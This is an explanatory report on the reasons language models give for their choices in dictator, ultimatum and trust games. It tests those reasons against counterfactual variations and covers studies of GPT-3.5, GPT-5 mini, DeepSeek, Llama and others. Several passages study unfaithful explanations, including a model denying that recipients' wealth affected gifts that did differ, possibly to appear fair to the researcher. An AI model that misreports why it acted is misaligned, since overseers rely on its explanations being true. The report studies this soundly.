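# The reasons language models give for splits, offers and returns in economic games

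## The three games and the ways a model states its reasons

Economists use a few simple money games to study how people share, bargain and trust. Researchers now have large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games. The prompt sets out the rules and the sum, and the model replies with an amount. It usually adds a reason, such as that an equal split is fair, that the other player might refuse a low offer, or that people in experiments give about this much. This text is a stated reason, whether it comes before or after the amount.

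Stated reasons are of interest because different motives can lead a player to choose the same amount. A player who offers half of $10 may care about equality or may only want to avoid a refusal. These motives would lead to different offers if the other player could not refuse. If the stated reason is reliable, an observer can use it to predict which offer the player would make.

### Three games with $10

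In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives $10 and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. A player who cares only about money would keep all of it, but most people give something. *An Outline of the Dictator Game* (Lehtinen, 2024) reports the main results from *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), which pooled the experiments. Across 129 papers, the average gift was about 28% of the money, or $2.80 out of $10, but few individuals gave close to that amount. Around 36% of dictators gave nothing, around 17% gave exactly half, and about 5% gave everything. A model that gave $2.80 every time would therefore match the human average but behave like very few people.

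In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse. A proposer offers part of the $10. If the responder accepts, both collect their shares; if not, neither gets anything. Cochard and Flage (2023), in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, set out the selfish solution by reasoning backwards. A responder who wants only money accepts any positive sum, so the proposer offers the smallest sum the rules allow, perhaps one cent. This solution assumes that the responder is selfish as well as the proposer. A selfish proposer who expects people to turn down anything under $3 does best by offering $3.

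People offer more than that. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) collected 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4%, about $4 out of $10. Responders refused 16.2% of offers. Average offers ranged from 26% in a Peruvian sample to 51% in a Japanese one. The usual interpretation is that proposers have some taste for fairness and also expect that responders may turn down small offers. The dictator game removes the threat of refusal, and average giving is lower there. But the two averages come from different participants and procedures, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much that threat adds to offers.

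In the trust game, the players can increase the total amount of money they share. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes the standard version, in which a sender starts with $10 and may pass any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples whatever the sender passes, and the receiver decides how much to send back. A selfish receiver returns nothing, so a selfish sender who foresees this passes nothing, and the pair miss out on the extra $20 that passing the whole $10 would have created.

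The return that leaves both players with the same amount depends on how much the receiver starts with. In the classic design the receiver also starts with $10, but *Aging and wisdom*, a paper on how economic decisions change with age, points out that in many replications the receiver starts with nothing. Suppose the sender passes $5. If the receiver started with nothing, a return of $5 leaves both players with $10. If the receiver started with $10, the same return leaves the sender with $10 and the receiver with $20, and only a return of $10 makes them equal. A model that returns $5 "so that we both end up with the same" has therefore given a correct reason only if the receiver started with nothing.

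Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. According to Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, senders in that collection passed an average of 50% of their money, and receivers returned an average of 37% of the amount available to them. A receiver who started with nothing and got $15 would return $5.55 at that rate, so the average sender came out slightly ahead. Kovacs and colleagues also ran the game with 7,236 people in six countries and asked them how much they expected to get back. Given those expectations, only about 44% of the sending decisions made sense as a way to earn money, so for people too, the amount is a poor guide to the motive.

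### Four ways to obtain a reason

The simplest way to get a model's reason for a decision is to ask for it afterwards. For example, the model offers $4, then explains the offer in the rest of its reply or in its answer to a follow-up question.

A researcher who wants replies in a uniform format may instead supply a template with labelled fields. If the field for the reason comes before the field for the amount, as it did for ultimatum offers in Araujo and Uhlig's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), the model has to write a sentence or two of justification before it gives the number.

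Step-by-step prompting, which tells the model to work through the problem before answering, produces more text. The reply may restate the rules, consider what the other player will do, compare a few possible offers and settle on one. Models trained to reason produce such text without the instruction. Their developers have them attempt large numbers of problems with checkable answers and reward the attempts that end correctly. The models then also write out long working for questions such as how to split $10. In this report, "reasoning text" refers to both the prompted and the trained kind. Several providers show users a summary of a trained model's reasoning text and withhold the original, so researchers may have only the summary to study.

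One reply can state reasons in several of these ways, which makes it easy to misjudge whether a reason came before the choice. When a model trained to reason gets a template with a reason field, it writes its reasoning text, then the reason field, then the amount. Although the field comes before the amount, the model may have settled on $5 several paragraphs earlier, in which case the field explains a choice already made.

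### What the order of the text can settle

Order matters because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and everything it has written so far. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

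Suppose a model has written "I offer $" and its probabilities for the next token are 70% for 5, 20% for 4 and 10% for 3. The draw comes out as 4. If the model then explains itself, it works from text that includes the 4, so it will write an explanation that suits an offer of $4. If the draw had come out as 5, the explanation would have suited $5. Tokens influence only the tokens that come after them, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce the number. The draw may be the only reason this reply offers $4 rather than $5. A reason could account for the probabilities, that is, why the model favours $5 over lower offers.

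An explanation that comes after the number is therefore always post hoc, because it played no part in producing the choice. It can still be correct, since the model has access to the prompt and the results of its earlier computations when it writes the explanation. If the chance of a refusal raised the probabilities of 5, 4 and 3, for example, a later sentence about refusals would be accurate. But the position of that sentence gives no reason to believe it.

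Text that comes before the number could have influenced it, but may still be a post hoc explanation. The prompt alone may be enough to fix the amount, so that the model would offer $5 with the reasoning, without it, or with quite different reasoning. A feature of the prompt may also affect both the text and the amount. If the prompt describes the other player as a person, that might make both friendly remarks and a high offer more likely, without the remarks contributing to the offer. The text can also affect the amount for reasons that have little to do with its argument. A paragraph that mentions "half" three times may raise the probability of the token 5 whatever the paragraph was arguing for.

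### Predictive, influential, faithful

A model acting as proposer in the $10 ultimatum game might write, "People often refuse low offers, so I will offer $5." Three questions about this reason require different procedures: whether it is predictive, whether the text influenced the choice, and whether the reason is faithful.

A researcher can test whether such reasons are predictive by collecting a few hundred replies that cover every amount and having someone guess each offer from the reasons alone. The reader will guess most offers correctly if talk of refusals goes with $5 and talk of any sum being better than nothing goes with $1. To test whether the text influenced the choice, the researcher can keep the game the same, delete the sentence about refusals or replace it with a claim that people accept whatever they get, and let the model continue from there to a new amount. A reason is faithful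 if it names what in fact influenced the choice, so the researcher can test the faithfulness of a reason about refusals by varying whether the responder can refuse.

Predictiveness, influence and faithfulness don't always occur together. Suppose a model always offers $5 to a person and $1 to a program. It writes about the risk of refusal when it offers $5, and says that any sum is better than nothing when it offers $1. Its reasons are highly predictive. But if deleting the stated reason doesn't change the offer, the text had no influence. If the model also offers people $5 when they have no power to refuse, the reason is unfaithful, because the offer depended on the kind of opponent, which the reason never mentions.

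Or suppose the sentence reads, "People often refuse low offers, and half is safe." Deleting it scatters the offers between $2 and $6, so the text influences the choice. Replacing it with "Half is a round number" brings the offers back to $5, and they stay at $5 when the responder loses the power to refuse. The offers therefore depend on the word "half" rather than the remark about refusals, which makes the text influential but not faithful.

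An explanation can also be faithful without influencing the offer, at least in principle. If a model names its offer first and mentions refusals afterwards, the explanation did not influence that offer, but it is faithful if the model's offers drop to $1 as soon as the responder can no longer refuse. A faithful reason may also be useless for prediction. "I weighed my own gain against the risk of a refusal" might be true of a model whether it offers $2 or $5.

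Published results often show that a model's stated reasons predict its choices, but leave open whether those reasons influence them. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. When the game ran for ten rounds, the reasoning text of Google's Gemini 3 models used words such as "trust" and "reputation" at high rates through round nine, then changed to "strategic" and "defect" in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from above 54% to zero in that round. A reader could have predicted the change in play from the text, but this doesn't establish that the text helped cause it. The prompt gives the number of rounds and the history of play, so the information that round ten is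 the last could explain both the vocabulary and the choice.

Psychologists had found this problem in people long before. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the higher mental processes behind their judgements, and can be unaware that something affected what they did. In the best-known case, shoppers compared stockings in a row and chose the rightmost about four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, they mentioned things like the fabric, and none mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that such answers rest on everyday ideas about what makes people like a thing, rather than on observation of the process itself. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article devoted to the stocking case, argues, however, that sceptical interpretations fail to identify what introspection is properly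 directed at. A shopper might be wrong about why she took the pair on the right but still be right about what she noticed in the fabric while choosing. Similarly, a model's stated reasons may mention something that figured in the computation but made no difference to the amount.

### Changing the game

A counterfactual test checks a stated reason by changing one feature of the game to see whether the choice changes as the reason implies. Researchers cannot send a shopper back to the same morning with the stockings in a different order, but they can come close to this with a model. They can run the same prompt with and without a change to one line, and compare a hundred replies to each version.

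When a model offers $5 and mentions refusals, the obvious test is to take away the responder's power to refuse. The offer should then fall if the risk of refusal was keeping it up, to zero for a purely selfish proposer, and stay the same if it was based on fairness. A second test is to raise the stake. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders refuse less often when the sum is larger, so a proposer worried about refusal has reason to offer a smaller share of $10,000 than of $10. A proposer who wants equality should still offer half.

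Economists have run tests of this kind on people. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by Cox in which some participants played the ordinary trust game while others faced the same decision with a receiver who could send nothing back. Senders passed $5.97 on average in the ordinary game and $3.63 in the other. A sender who explains a transfer by the hope of a return is therefore naming a real influence, on average, but one that accounts for well under half of the money. In a similar test, receivers sent back $4.94 when the sender had chosen to pass the money and $2.06 when the sender had not, which suggests that repaying trust is a real motive but not the only one.

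A single change to the game rarely separates all the candidate explanations. If the responder can no longer refuse, fairness predicts that the offer stays at $5, but so does the pull of half as a focal point, an answer that stands out whatever payoffs it produces. Telling the two apart requires a game in which splitting the items in half gives unequal payoffs. For example, the players could divide twelve chips, each worth $1 to the proposer and $2 to the responder. Giving the responder four chips leaves both players with $8, whereas giving six leaves the proposer with $6 and the responder with $12. A model that offers six chips "because it is fair to end up equal" fails this test, unless it got the arithmetic wrong, which is worth checking separately.

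Negative results also need care, because a proposer might have two motives that are each sufficient for a $5 offer, and removing either one would then leave the offer unchanged. With models, a changed offer can be ambiguous too. Removing the responder's power to refuse turns the ultimatum game into the dictator game, which has its own large literature and well-known average, both very probably included in training text. If a model's offer falls from $4 to about $3, it may have responded to the missing risk, or it may have recognised the dictator game and reproduced the usual answer. A less familiar variation is more informative, such as one that keeps the responder's veto but states that the responder is a simple program set to accept every offer.

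## Appeals to fairness when a model splits money

The recipient in the dictator game cannot refuse, so a model that gives away $5 of its $10 cannot explain the gift by the risk of refusal. It may write instead that an equal split is fair. That reason fits a $5 gift in the ordinary game. But if it means that both players should end up with the same amount, it implies a different gift when a dollar given away is worth more or less than a dollar kept.

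### What a dislike of unequal payoffs implies

A standard formula for this motive comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They wanted to explain why people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when they bargain in pairs, and showed that the puzzle goes away if some people care about equity. For two players, the function is:

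U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the player's own payoff, y is the other player's, and U is how much the player values the outcome. When the player is behind, each dollar of the gap lowers U by α, which economists often call envy. When the player is ahead, each dollar of the gap lowers U by β, or guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, since people mind being behind more than being ahead, and that β lies between 0 and 1.

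If a dictator with a β of 0.6 keeps all $10, the gap is $10 and the penalty is $6, so the outcome is worth $4 to the dictator. An equal split is worth $5, so the dictator prefers it. With a β of 0.4, keeping everything is worth $6, so the dictator gives nothing.

If the experimenter multiplies each dollar given by m before it reaches the recipient, a dictator who gives g dollars out of $10 keeps 10 − g, and the recipient gets m × g. These payoffs are equal when g = 10/(1 + m). That is $5 when m is 1, $2.50 when m is 3 (both players end up with $7.50), and $6.67 when m is 0.5 (both end up with $3.33).

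While the dictator is ahead, giving one more dollar costs $1 and narrows the gap by 1 + m dollars, so it is worthwhile if β is greater than 1/(1 + m). This condition is the same for every dollar, so the dictator either gives nothing or gives until the payoffs are equal. Giving more than that would lower the dictator's utility, because it would cost money and put the dictator behind.

These thresholds make some multipliers better tests than others. A dictator who gives $5 in the ordinary game because of inequality aversion must have a β of at least 0.5. The threshold at m = 3 is only 0.25, so this dictator must give $2.50 there. A model that still gives $5 at m = 3 does not fit the function. At m = 0.5 the threshold rises to 0.67, and a dictator with a β of 0.6 would give nothing because equality costs too much. A model that stops giving at m = 0.5 may therefore still be averse to inequality.

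The inequality-aversion function simplifies even people's behavior. In the ordinary dictator game, it predicts that dictators give either nothing or half, except for a dictator exactly on the threshold, but just over half of the dictators in Engel's collection gave one of those amounts. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used the ultimatum game to estimate both parameters for language models, treating refusals of low offers as a sign of envy and generous offers as a sign of guilt. The dictator game isolates guilt better, because the dictator's offer can't be refused. Economists at the Federal Reserve have also estimated models' inequality aversion.

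### Other motives that lead to $5

A dictator might instead care about the total both players receive, which is 10 + (m − 1) × g. A dictator who cared only about the total would give all $10 when m is above 1 and nothing when m is below 1. Most people who care about the total presumably care about other things too, so the usual prediction is only that they give more as m rises.

Economists often describe such mixtures with a second function, which Fisman and colleagues fitted to the choices of Yale law students, as *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) recounts:

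U = [a · x^ρ + (1 − a) · y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight a measures how much the dictator favours their own payoff, and ρ measures how far they will sacrifice equality for a larger total. If the dictator weights both players equally (a = 0.5), the best gift g satisfies g/(10 − g) = m^(ρ/(1 − ρ)). Very negative values of ρ push the split towards equal payoffs, and values close to 1 push it towards the largest total. The table shows the gifts out of $10.

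| What the dictator aims at | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | $6.67 | $5 | $2.50 |
| Half, as a focal point | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| A compromise between total and equality (ρ = 0.5) | $3.33 | $5 | $7.50 |
| The largest total | $0 | any amount | $10 |

The middle column is the ordinary game, where a gift of $5 fits every row. The outer columns separate the rows, with one exception. When ρ is close to 0, the exponent is too, and the dictator gives about $5 at every multiplier. With a higher multiplier, each dollar given brings the recipient more, but the recipient also needs fewer of the dictator's dollars, and the two effects cancel out. So a constant gift of half could come from a focal point or from a real preference about payoffs.

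Economists have also varied the value of a gift in experiments with human dictators. Andreoni and Miller had people divide tokens that were worth more to the dictator in some rounds and more to the recipient in others, and *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) cites their results as evidence that some dictators value efficiency. A dictator who gives almost nothing at any multiplier, however, reveals little about how they would weigh equality against the total payout. Fisman and colleagues estimate that 78% of the law students put their own income first, and *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* argues that the students' ρ therefore partly reflects self-interest.

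### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with a multiplier

Brookins and Debacker found that GPT-3.5 tended to give away half of its money in the ordinary dictator game, and they interpreted this as fairness. Dodivers and Rafaï (2025), in *Uncovering the Fairness of AI*, repeated the experiment with a multiplier on the gift to distinguish between inequality aversion, altruism and a focal point as explanations. They concluded that GPT-3.5's gifts reflected a focal point. Altruism explained the later GPT-4o's choices better than inequality aversion did.

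If "fair" means equal payoffs, neither model's giving supports fairness as an explanation. GPT-3.5's gifts don't follow that motive. The mismatch is less obvious for GPT-4o, because an altruist does care about the recipient. But this kind of altruist gives more when each dollar does more good, while someone who wants equal payoffs gives less. If GPT-4o said it wanted equal payoffs, an observer who believed it would wrongly expect its gifts to shrink as each dollar did more good.

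The GPT-3.5 finding is strong evidence against equal payoffs but weaker evidence for a focal point, because a preference with ρ near 0 would also produce a constant half. I would still bet on the focal point for a model of that generation, since the alternative requires two effects to cancel exactly.

 

Both models are also several generations old, and the contrast between them is a reason not to assume that either result holds for current models. Dodivers and Rafaï conclude that experimenters should try many versions of a game before they attribute a preference to a model.

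### Eight models and the wording of their answers

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, kept the value of a gift fixed and varied the wording of the game. They tested eight models, half of them from 2023 or 2024: DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The basic task was to divide $10 with another participant. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each ten times, for up to 100 answers per model in each setting.

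They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time, with eight variations of each. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Some were a single line, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and others were long prompts associated with commercial chatbots. The amounts included numbers with ten or twenty decimal places, and the units included various currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice. The models answered in their own words, and each then converted its own answer into an amount kept and an amount given.

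Most models centred on an equal split in every setting, and DeepSeek and Claude hardly departed from it. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, while Qwen was more likely than the others to favour itself. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the effect of system prompts. It lists DeepSeek and Llama among the models that a long prompt made much more generous, but elsewhere describes DeepSeek as close to half in every setting and Llama as largely unaffected.

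Inequality aversion cannot explain gifts above half in this game, because the dictator gives up money and ends up with less than the recipient. Einwiller and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the models' generosity, including biases from training, a lack of self-interest, and reliance on fairness as a safe answer. Reliance on fairness would explain the equal splits but not the larger gifts. Gemini's behaviour is even harder to explain by any principle, because it gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency.

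Einwiller and colleagues measured how much justification a model offered by counting if-clauses and discourse markers such as "because" and "therefore" in its answers. They also counted epistemic markers such as "I think" and "definitely" to gauge how firmly it committed itself. DeepSeek stood out on both measures. Under every system prompt, it used more discourse markers, and a wider variety of them, when it proposed an equal split than when it favoured one side. GPT-4.1 mini and the other models offered little justification.

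Einwiller and colleagues take DeepSeek's richer wording as a sign of deeper reasoning, but the counts cannot establish that. They measure how much argument a model's answer contains, without distinguishing an argument about equal payoffs from one about politeness. A model could also have learned to attach a longer justification to equal splits without using it to choose them, and DeepSeek made few unequal splits for comparison. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, looked for textual markers of human decision-making in models' reasoning about dictator games and did not find them consistently.

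### Reasons a model endorses after it has chosen

Instead of counting words, researchers can ask the model which considerations mattered. Henry (2024) did this in *Prompting Fairness*, using GPT-3.5 Turbo over 101 rounds. In about 70 of them, the model was the dictator and had $100 to divide, and it gave $50 in most of these. In the last 40 rounds, Henry assigned the model a persona, either a human resources executive or a rancher, and described the recipient as either a millionaire or someone in need of the money. After each round, she asked why it had chosen the amount and whether the recipient's identity had affected the decision.

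As the executive, the model gave the recipient in need $50 in all ten rounds, and each time answered that the need had affected its choice. It gave the millionaire less than $50 in six of ten rounds, but answered that the wealth had made no difference. As the rancher, it gave a recipient in need $80 once and $100 once, and gave the millionaire less than $50 in eight rounds. It again answered that need had affected its choices but wealth had not.

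Henry concludes that the millionaire's status did affect the giving, contrary to what the model claimed. This is plausible, since the model had consistently given $50 before it had a persona. But every round with a persona also included information about the recipient's finances. Perhaps the executive persona alone would have given less than $50 in most rounds. In that case, the recipient's need raised the gifts, the millionaire's wealth had no effect, and both of the model's answers were correct. Ten rounds with each persona and no information about the recipient would have settled this.

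At the end, Henry asked the model to agree or disagree with seven statements about deservingness, need and fairness. The model agreed that the money was rightfully its own and that the recipient had not earned it. It disagreed that it deserved the money more than the recipient did, or that sharing would be unfair. These answers are consistent, but they fit a gift of $10 almost as well as one of $50, so they are little help in predicting how much the model would give.

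The answers about wealth are easier to check. The model rejected the ideas that a poor recipient deserves the money more and that the model itself deserves it more when the recipient is rich, saying that financial status "should not impact" its decision. But its gifts to rich and poor recipients differed. This mismatch doesn't depend on the missing rounds, because financial status affected the gifts whether need raised them or wealth lowered them.

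Henry suggests that the model was trying to appear fair to the researcher. A simpler possibility is that the model gives the usual principled answer when asked whether wealth should matter, but produces a different kind of text when given a story about a rancher and a millionaire. The model answered each statement only once, so some answers might change on a second run. The direction of the effect may also vary between games. In the bargaining experiment in *ChatGPT's financial discrimination between rich and poor* (2024), ChatGPT's offers favoured rich receivers, whereas people favoured poor ones.

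### "Fair" as a rule for dividing the sum

The test so far is based on reading "an equal split is fair" as a claim about final payoffs. It could also be a claim about the money before it is multiplied. A model that gives $5 at every multiplier might be following a rule that each player should get half of that money, and "fair" would then accurately describe what it does.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) describes a theory of human giving that lends this reading some support. In the theory, dictators feel psychological discomfort when they depart from the social norm of an equal split, and they feel more of it the larger the departure and the more inclined they are to follow rules. The theory does not require dictators to dislike inequality itself. In the ordinary game, it also leaves open whether the norm is to split the $10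 equally or to equalize the payoffs, because the two coincide.

The theory of fair division also supports splitting the tokens equally. An allocation is proportional if each of two people gets at least half of what the whole would be worth to them, and envy-free if neither would rather have the other's share. Suppose the players divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the dictator and $3 to the recipient. With five tokens each, the dictator has $5 out of a possible $10 and the recipient has $15 out of a possible $30, so the split is proportional. It is also envy-free, because neither player would gain by swapping tokens. It fails only the standard of equal payoffs, which *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) treats as a separate principle called equitability. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) cites experiments in which people, too, often struggled to distinguish between fairness criteria.

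Evidence from inside a model is ambiguous in the same way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3.1 8B as a dictator using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components called features. The model gave 46.4% of $100 on average when it could answer only with a number. They labelled features by the words each made more likely, and their list for "fairness" contains "equal" and "equity" alongside "half", "middle" and "50". A feature that promotes "split" and "50" therefore counts as fairness, but it could just as well represent a focal point.

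Zhang and colleagues also pushed the model's internal activity in the direction that separates a "generous" prompt from a "selfish" one. The model then gave more in versions of the game with multipliers of 0.25 and 4. Equal payoffs would require a gift of $80 in the first version and $20 in the second, so a push towards equality should raise giving in the second only if the model started below $20. The direction therefore looks more like general generosity than a concern for equal payoffs, though this depends on how much the model gave before the push.

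A game in which the players start out equal would separate the two meanings of "fair" more sharply. *Direct Tests* describes one in which both players have $10 if the dictator gives nothing, and each dollar the dictator gives adds $3 to the recipient's payoff. A dictator who wants equal payoffs should keep the whole $10, while one who gives half of the available money will end up with $5 and leave the recipient with $25.

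A rule of equal division is harder to distinguish from a focal point, since both predict half at every multiplier. Odd amounts help a little. In Einwiller and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to half even when the sum had many decimal places, so they were following a proportion rather than repeating a familiar number. Adding a third player would help more, because equal division would then require a third for each person, while half would remain as conspicuous as before. A true fairness rule should also respond to relevant facts, such as the recipient having earned the money.

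All of these tests assume that the model can work out the payoffs. *LLM economicus?* checked this by having the model calculate what each player would receive. The same check would make the multiplier test easier to interpret. If a model gives $5 at m = 3 and writes that $5 for itself and $15 for the recipient is fair, it is applying a standard other than equal payoffs, but if it writes that both players end up with $5, it has made an arithmetic mistake.

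## Acceptance risk and expected payoff when a model makes an offer

Models often explain an ultimatum offer by citing the risk that the responder would refuse a lower one. This reason supports a higher offer only up to a point, since each extra dollar makes a refusal less likely but leaves the proposer with less.

### The offer that earns the most

If a proposer offers s dollars out of $10, the amount it can expect to earn on average is:

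expected payoff = P(s) × (10 − s)

Here P(s) is the probability that the responder accepts. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.20 | $9 | $1.80 |
| $2 | 0.45 | $8 | $3.60 |
| $3 | 0.70 | $7 | $4.90 |
| $4 | 0.90 | $6 | $5.40 |
| $5 | 1.00 | $5 | $5.00 |

The best offer is $4. Raising the offer from $3 to $4 increases the expected payoff by 50 cents, because the better chance of acceptance outweighs the extra dollar given up. Raising it from $4 to $5 removes the remaining risk of rejection but lowers the expected payoff by 40 cents.

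A proposer who only wanted to avoid a refusal would offer at least $5 and would have no reason to prefer $5 to $9, since the responder is certain to accept either. Both kinds of proposer could truthfully write that a low offer might fail, so a reader can't tell from that sentence which kind wrote it. A proposer who dislikes risk might also take a certain $5 over a 90% chance of $6. With these probabilities, though, disliking risk is not a reason to offer more than $5.

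The size of the pie matters only if it changes the responder's behavior. Suppose that with $10,000 at stake, the chances of acceptance rise to 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.97 and 1 for offers of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The best offer is then 30%, with an expected payoff of $6,300. The direction of this change matches the lower refusal rates that Oosterbeek and colleagues found for larger sums.

The model also has to estimate how likely each offer is to be accepted, and models have differed in how they predict responders will behave. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), the most capable model tested simulated responders who almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted 10% or less. The smaller models' responders accepted low and high offers at the same rate, so a proposer who expected such responders would do best with the smallest possible offer.

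### Six models and four stakes

Araujo and Uhlig had six models propose splits of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. They ran five of the models on an ordinary notebook computer: Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 7B, two Llama models and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The sixth was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The Llama and Mistral models date from 2023 and 2024, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

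The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. With four stakes, this made 16 conditions. Each prompt asked how much to propose "and why", and the model had to write its reason before the amounts. Araujo and Uhlig began with 100 runs per condition and settled on 50 because the answers varied so little.

The table shows each model's average offer, followed by the estimated effect of changing the stake or the players, in percentage points.

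| Model | Average offer | Stake ten times larger | Responder is a person, not an AI | Model advises a person instead of playing for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | no clear change | +6.8 | −10.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | −23.6 | no clear change |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | −4.8 | +27.2 | −12.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −6.0 | no clear change | −71.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | +6.6 | no clear change |
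| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −15.6 | +12.9 | −5.3 |

Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the stake rose. A proposer worried about refusals should do this, because people are more willing to accept when the sum is large, but DeepSeek's offers fit that explanation less well. When it played for itself, it offered another AI about 54% of $10 but only 6% of $10,000, while it offered a person about half at every stake. If it had been responding to people's greater willingness to accept, its offers to people should have fallen too.

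The larger Llama model offered another AI about 92% of $10 when it played for itself, and about 7% when it advised a person. The responder was an AI in both cases, so the risk of refusal can hardly explain such a large difference. The cases differed in who would keep the rest of the money. A model that gives weight to reaching a deal but none to its own money might offer whatever looks safest when playing for itself, and bargain harder for a person. Araujo and Uhlig did not test this idea. They suggest that training on human feedback, which rewards helpful and polite answers, may have produced the offers above half.

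Stake and player types together account for 94% of the variation in DeepSeek's offers but only 14% in Mistral's. Someone who knows the stake and player types can therefore predict DeepSeek's offer well without reading the reason it gives.

### Refusals, fairness and the advice to offer $9

Araujo and Uhlig sort the models' reasons into three groups, one of which, the "helpful assistant" reasons, accompanies offers of more than half. In these, the models treat refusal as the main danger and recommend giving up money to prevent it. They mention fairness mostly as a way to win acceptance. In one case, Mistral advised a person facing an AI responder to keep $1 and offer $9, and called this fair.

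The advice makes a refusal unlikely, but it earns the person at most $1. An offer of $5 would earn more on average unless the responder refused it over 80% of the time. When Mistral played an AI responder facing a person, the lowest share it would accept averaged a little under half, which doesn't suggest such a high refusal rate.

Some of these reasons instead justify a generous offer as safer because the responder's needs or minimum acceptable offer is unknown. Suppose the proposer knows nothing about the responder and considers every minimum from $0 to $10 equally likely. An offer of s then has an s/10 chance of success, and the expected payoff, s/10 × (10 − s), is highest at $5, so a proposer who wants to maximize it has no reason to offer more than half. Risk aversion can push the best offer higher, but $9 would be best only for a proposer so risk-averse that doubling their money makes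 it only about 8% more valuable to them.

The "game theorist" reasons follow the selfish solution, in which the proposer offers the minimum because the responder will accept any positive sum. GPT-5 mini used this argument to recommend an offer of 1%. Many of these reasons also include the risk that the responder will punish an unfair offer, as grounds for a more generous split. The selfish solution implies a tiny offer at every stake, and GPT-5 mini's offers stayed low as the stake rose. The model offered more to people than to AIs, which the risk of punishment could explain if it considers people more likely to refuse.

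The "social norm follower" reasons emphasize equity but also include acceptance. DeepSeek, for example, proposed splitting $10 equally to maximize "the total utility for both parties" and give both an incentive to accept. If total utility is measured in dollars, maximizing it doesn't favor an equal split, because every accepted offer pays the two players $10 in total.

Concern about acceptance appears in all three groups, alongside offers as different as 1% and 90%. Appeals to fairness are also a poor guide to the size of an offer. Araujo and Uhlig found that many models moved away from equal splits when the stake or opponent changed but kept using the language of fairness. This is inconsistent if "fair" means equal payoffs, but not if it means "likely to be accepted", in which case the word gives an observer little idea of the amount.

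Araujo and Uhlig report that "a large fraction" of the reasons treat refusal as the main danger, but they give no frequencies for the three groups and no breakdown by offer. It is therefore unclear whether talk of refusals is more common with a $9 offer than with a $5 one. Araujo and Uhlig add that some reasons misuse game-theory terms, and that copying from the experimental literature seems to play little or no role.

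In a revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig state that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". That goes further than the evidence supports. In the original paper, they warn that the reasons do not reliably show how a model arrived at an offer, and the experiment never removed the responder's power to refuse. The safer conclusion is that models often cite the risk of refusal to justify very generous offers, whether or not that risk produces the offers.

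### How much money the offers give up

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how far the offers fell short of the best available payoff. They assumed that a responder accepts any offer at or above a fixed threshold and refuses anything lower. The most a proposer can earn is then the whole pie minus the threshold, and the forgone payoff is:

forgone share = (best payoff − actual payoff) / best payoff

The acceptance threshold for human responders is set at 25% of the pie, so a proposer dividing $10 does best by offering $2.50 and keeping $7.50. The proposer gives up 20% of that $7.50 by offering $4, 33% by offering $5, and 87% by offering $9. Offering $2 loses all of it, because the responder refuses.

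A model can therefore score high on this measure by offering too much or too little. The larger Llama model forgoes more than 96% when it plays for itself, because it gives almost everything away. When advising a person who faces another person, Gemma forgoes 100% because it recommends offering almost nothing, and GPT-5 mini forgoes about 92%, also because its offers are too low. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that none of this maximizes expected payoff, and that it is consistent with the models' stated aim of securing acceptance. Llama's offers fit that aim, but by this measure Gemma and GPT-5 mini risk rejection too much.

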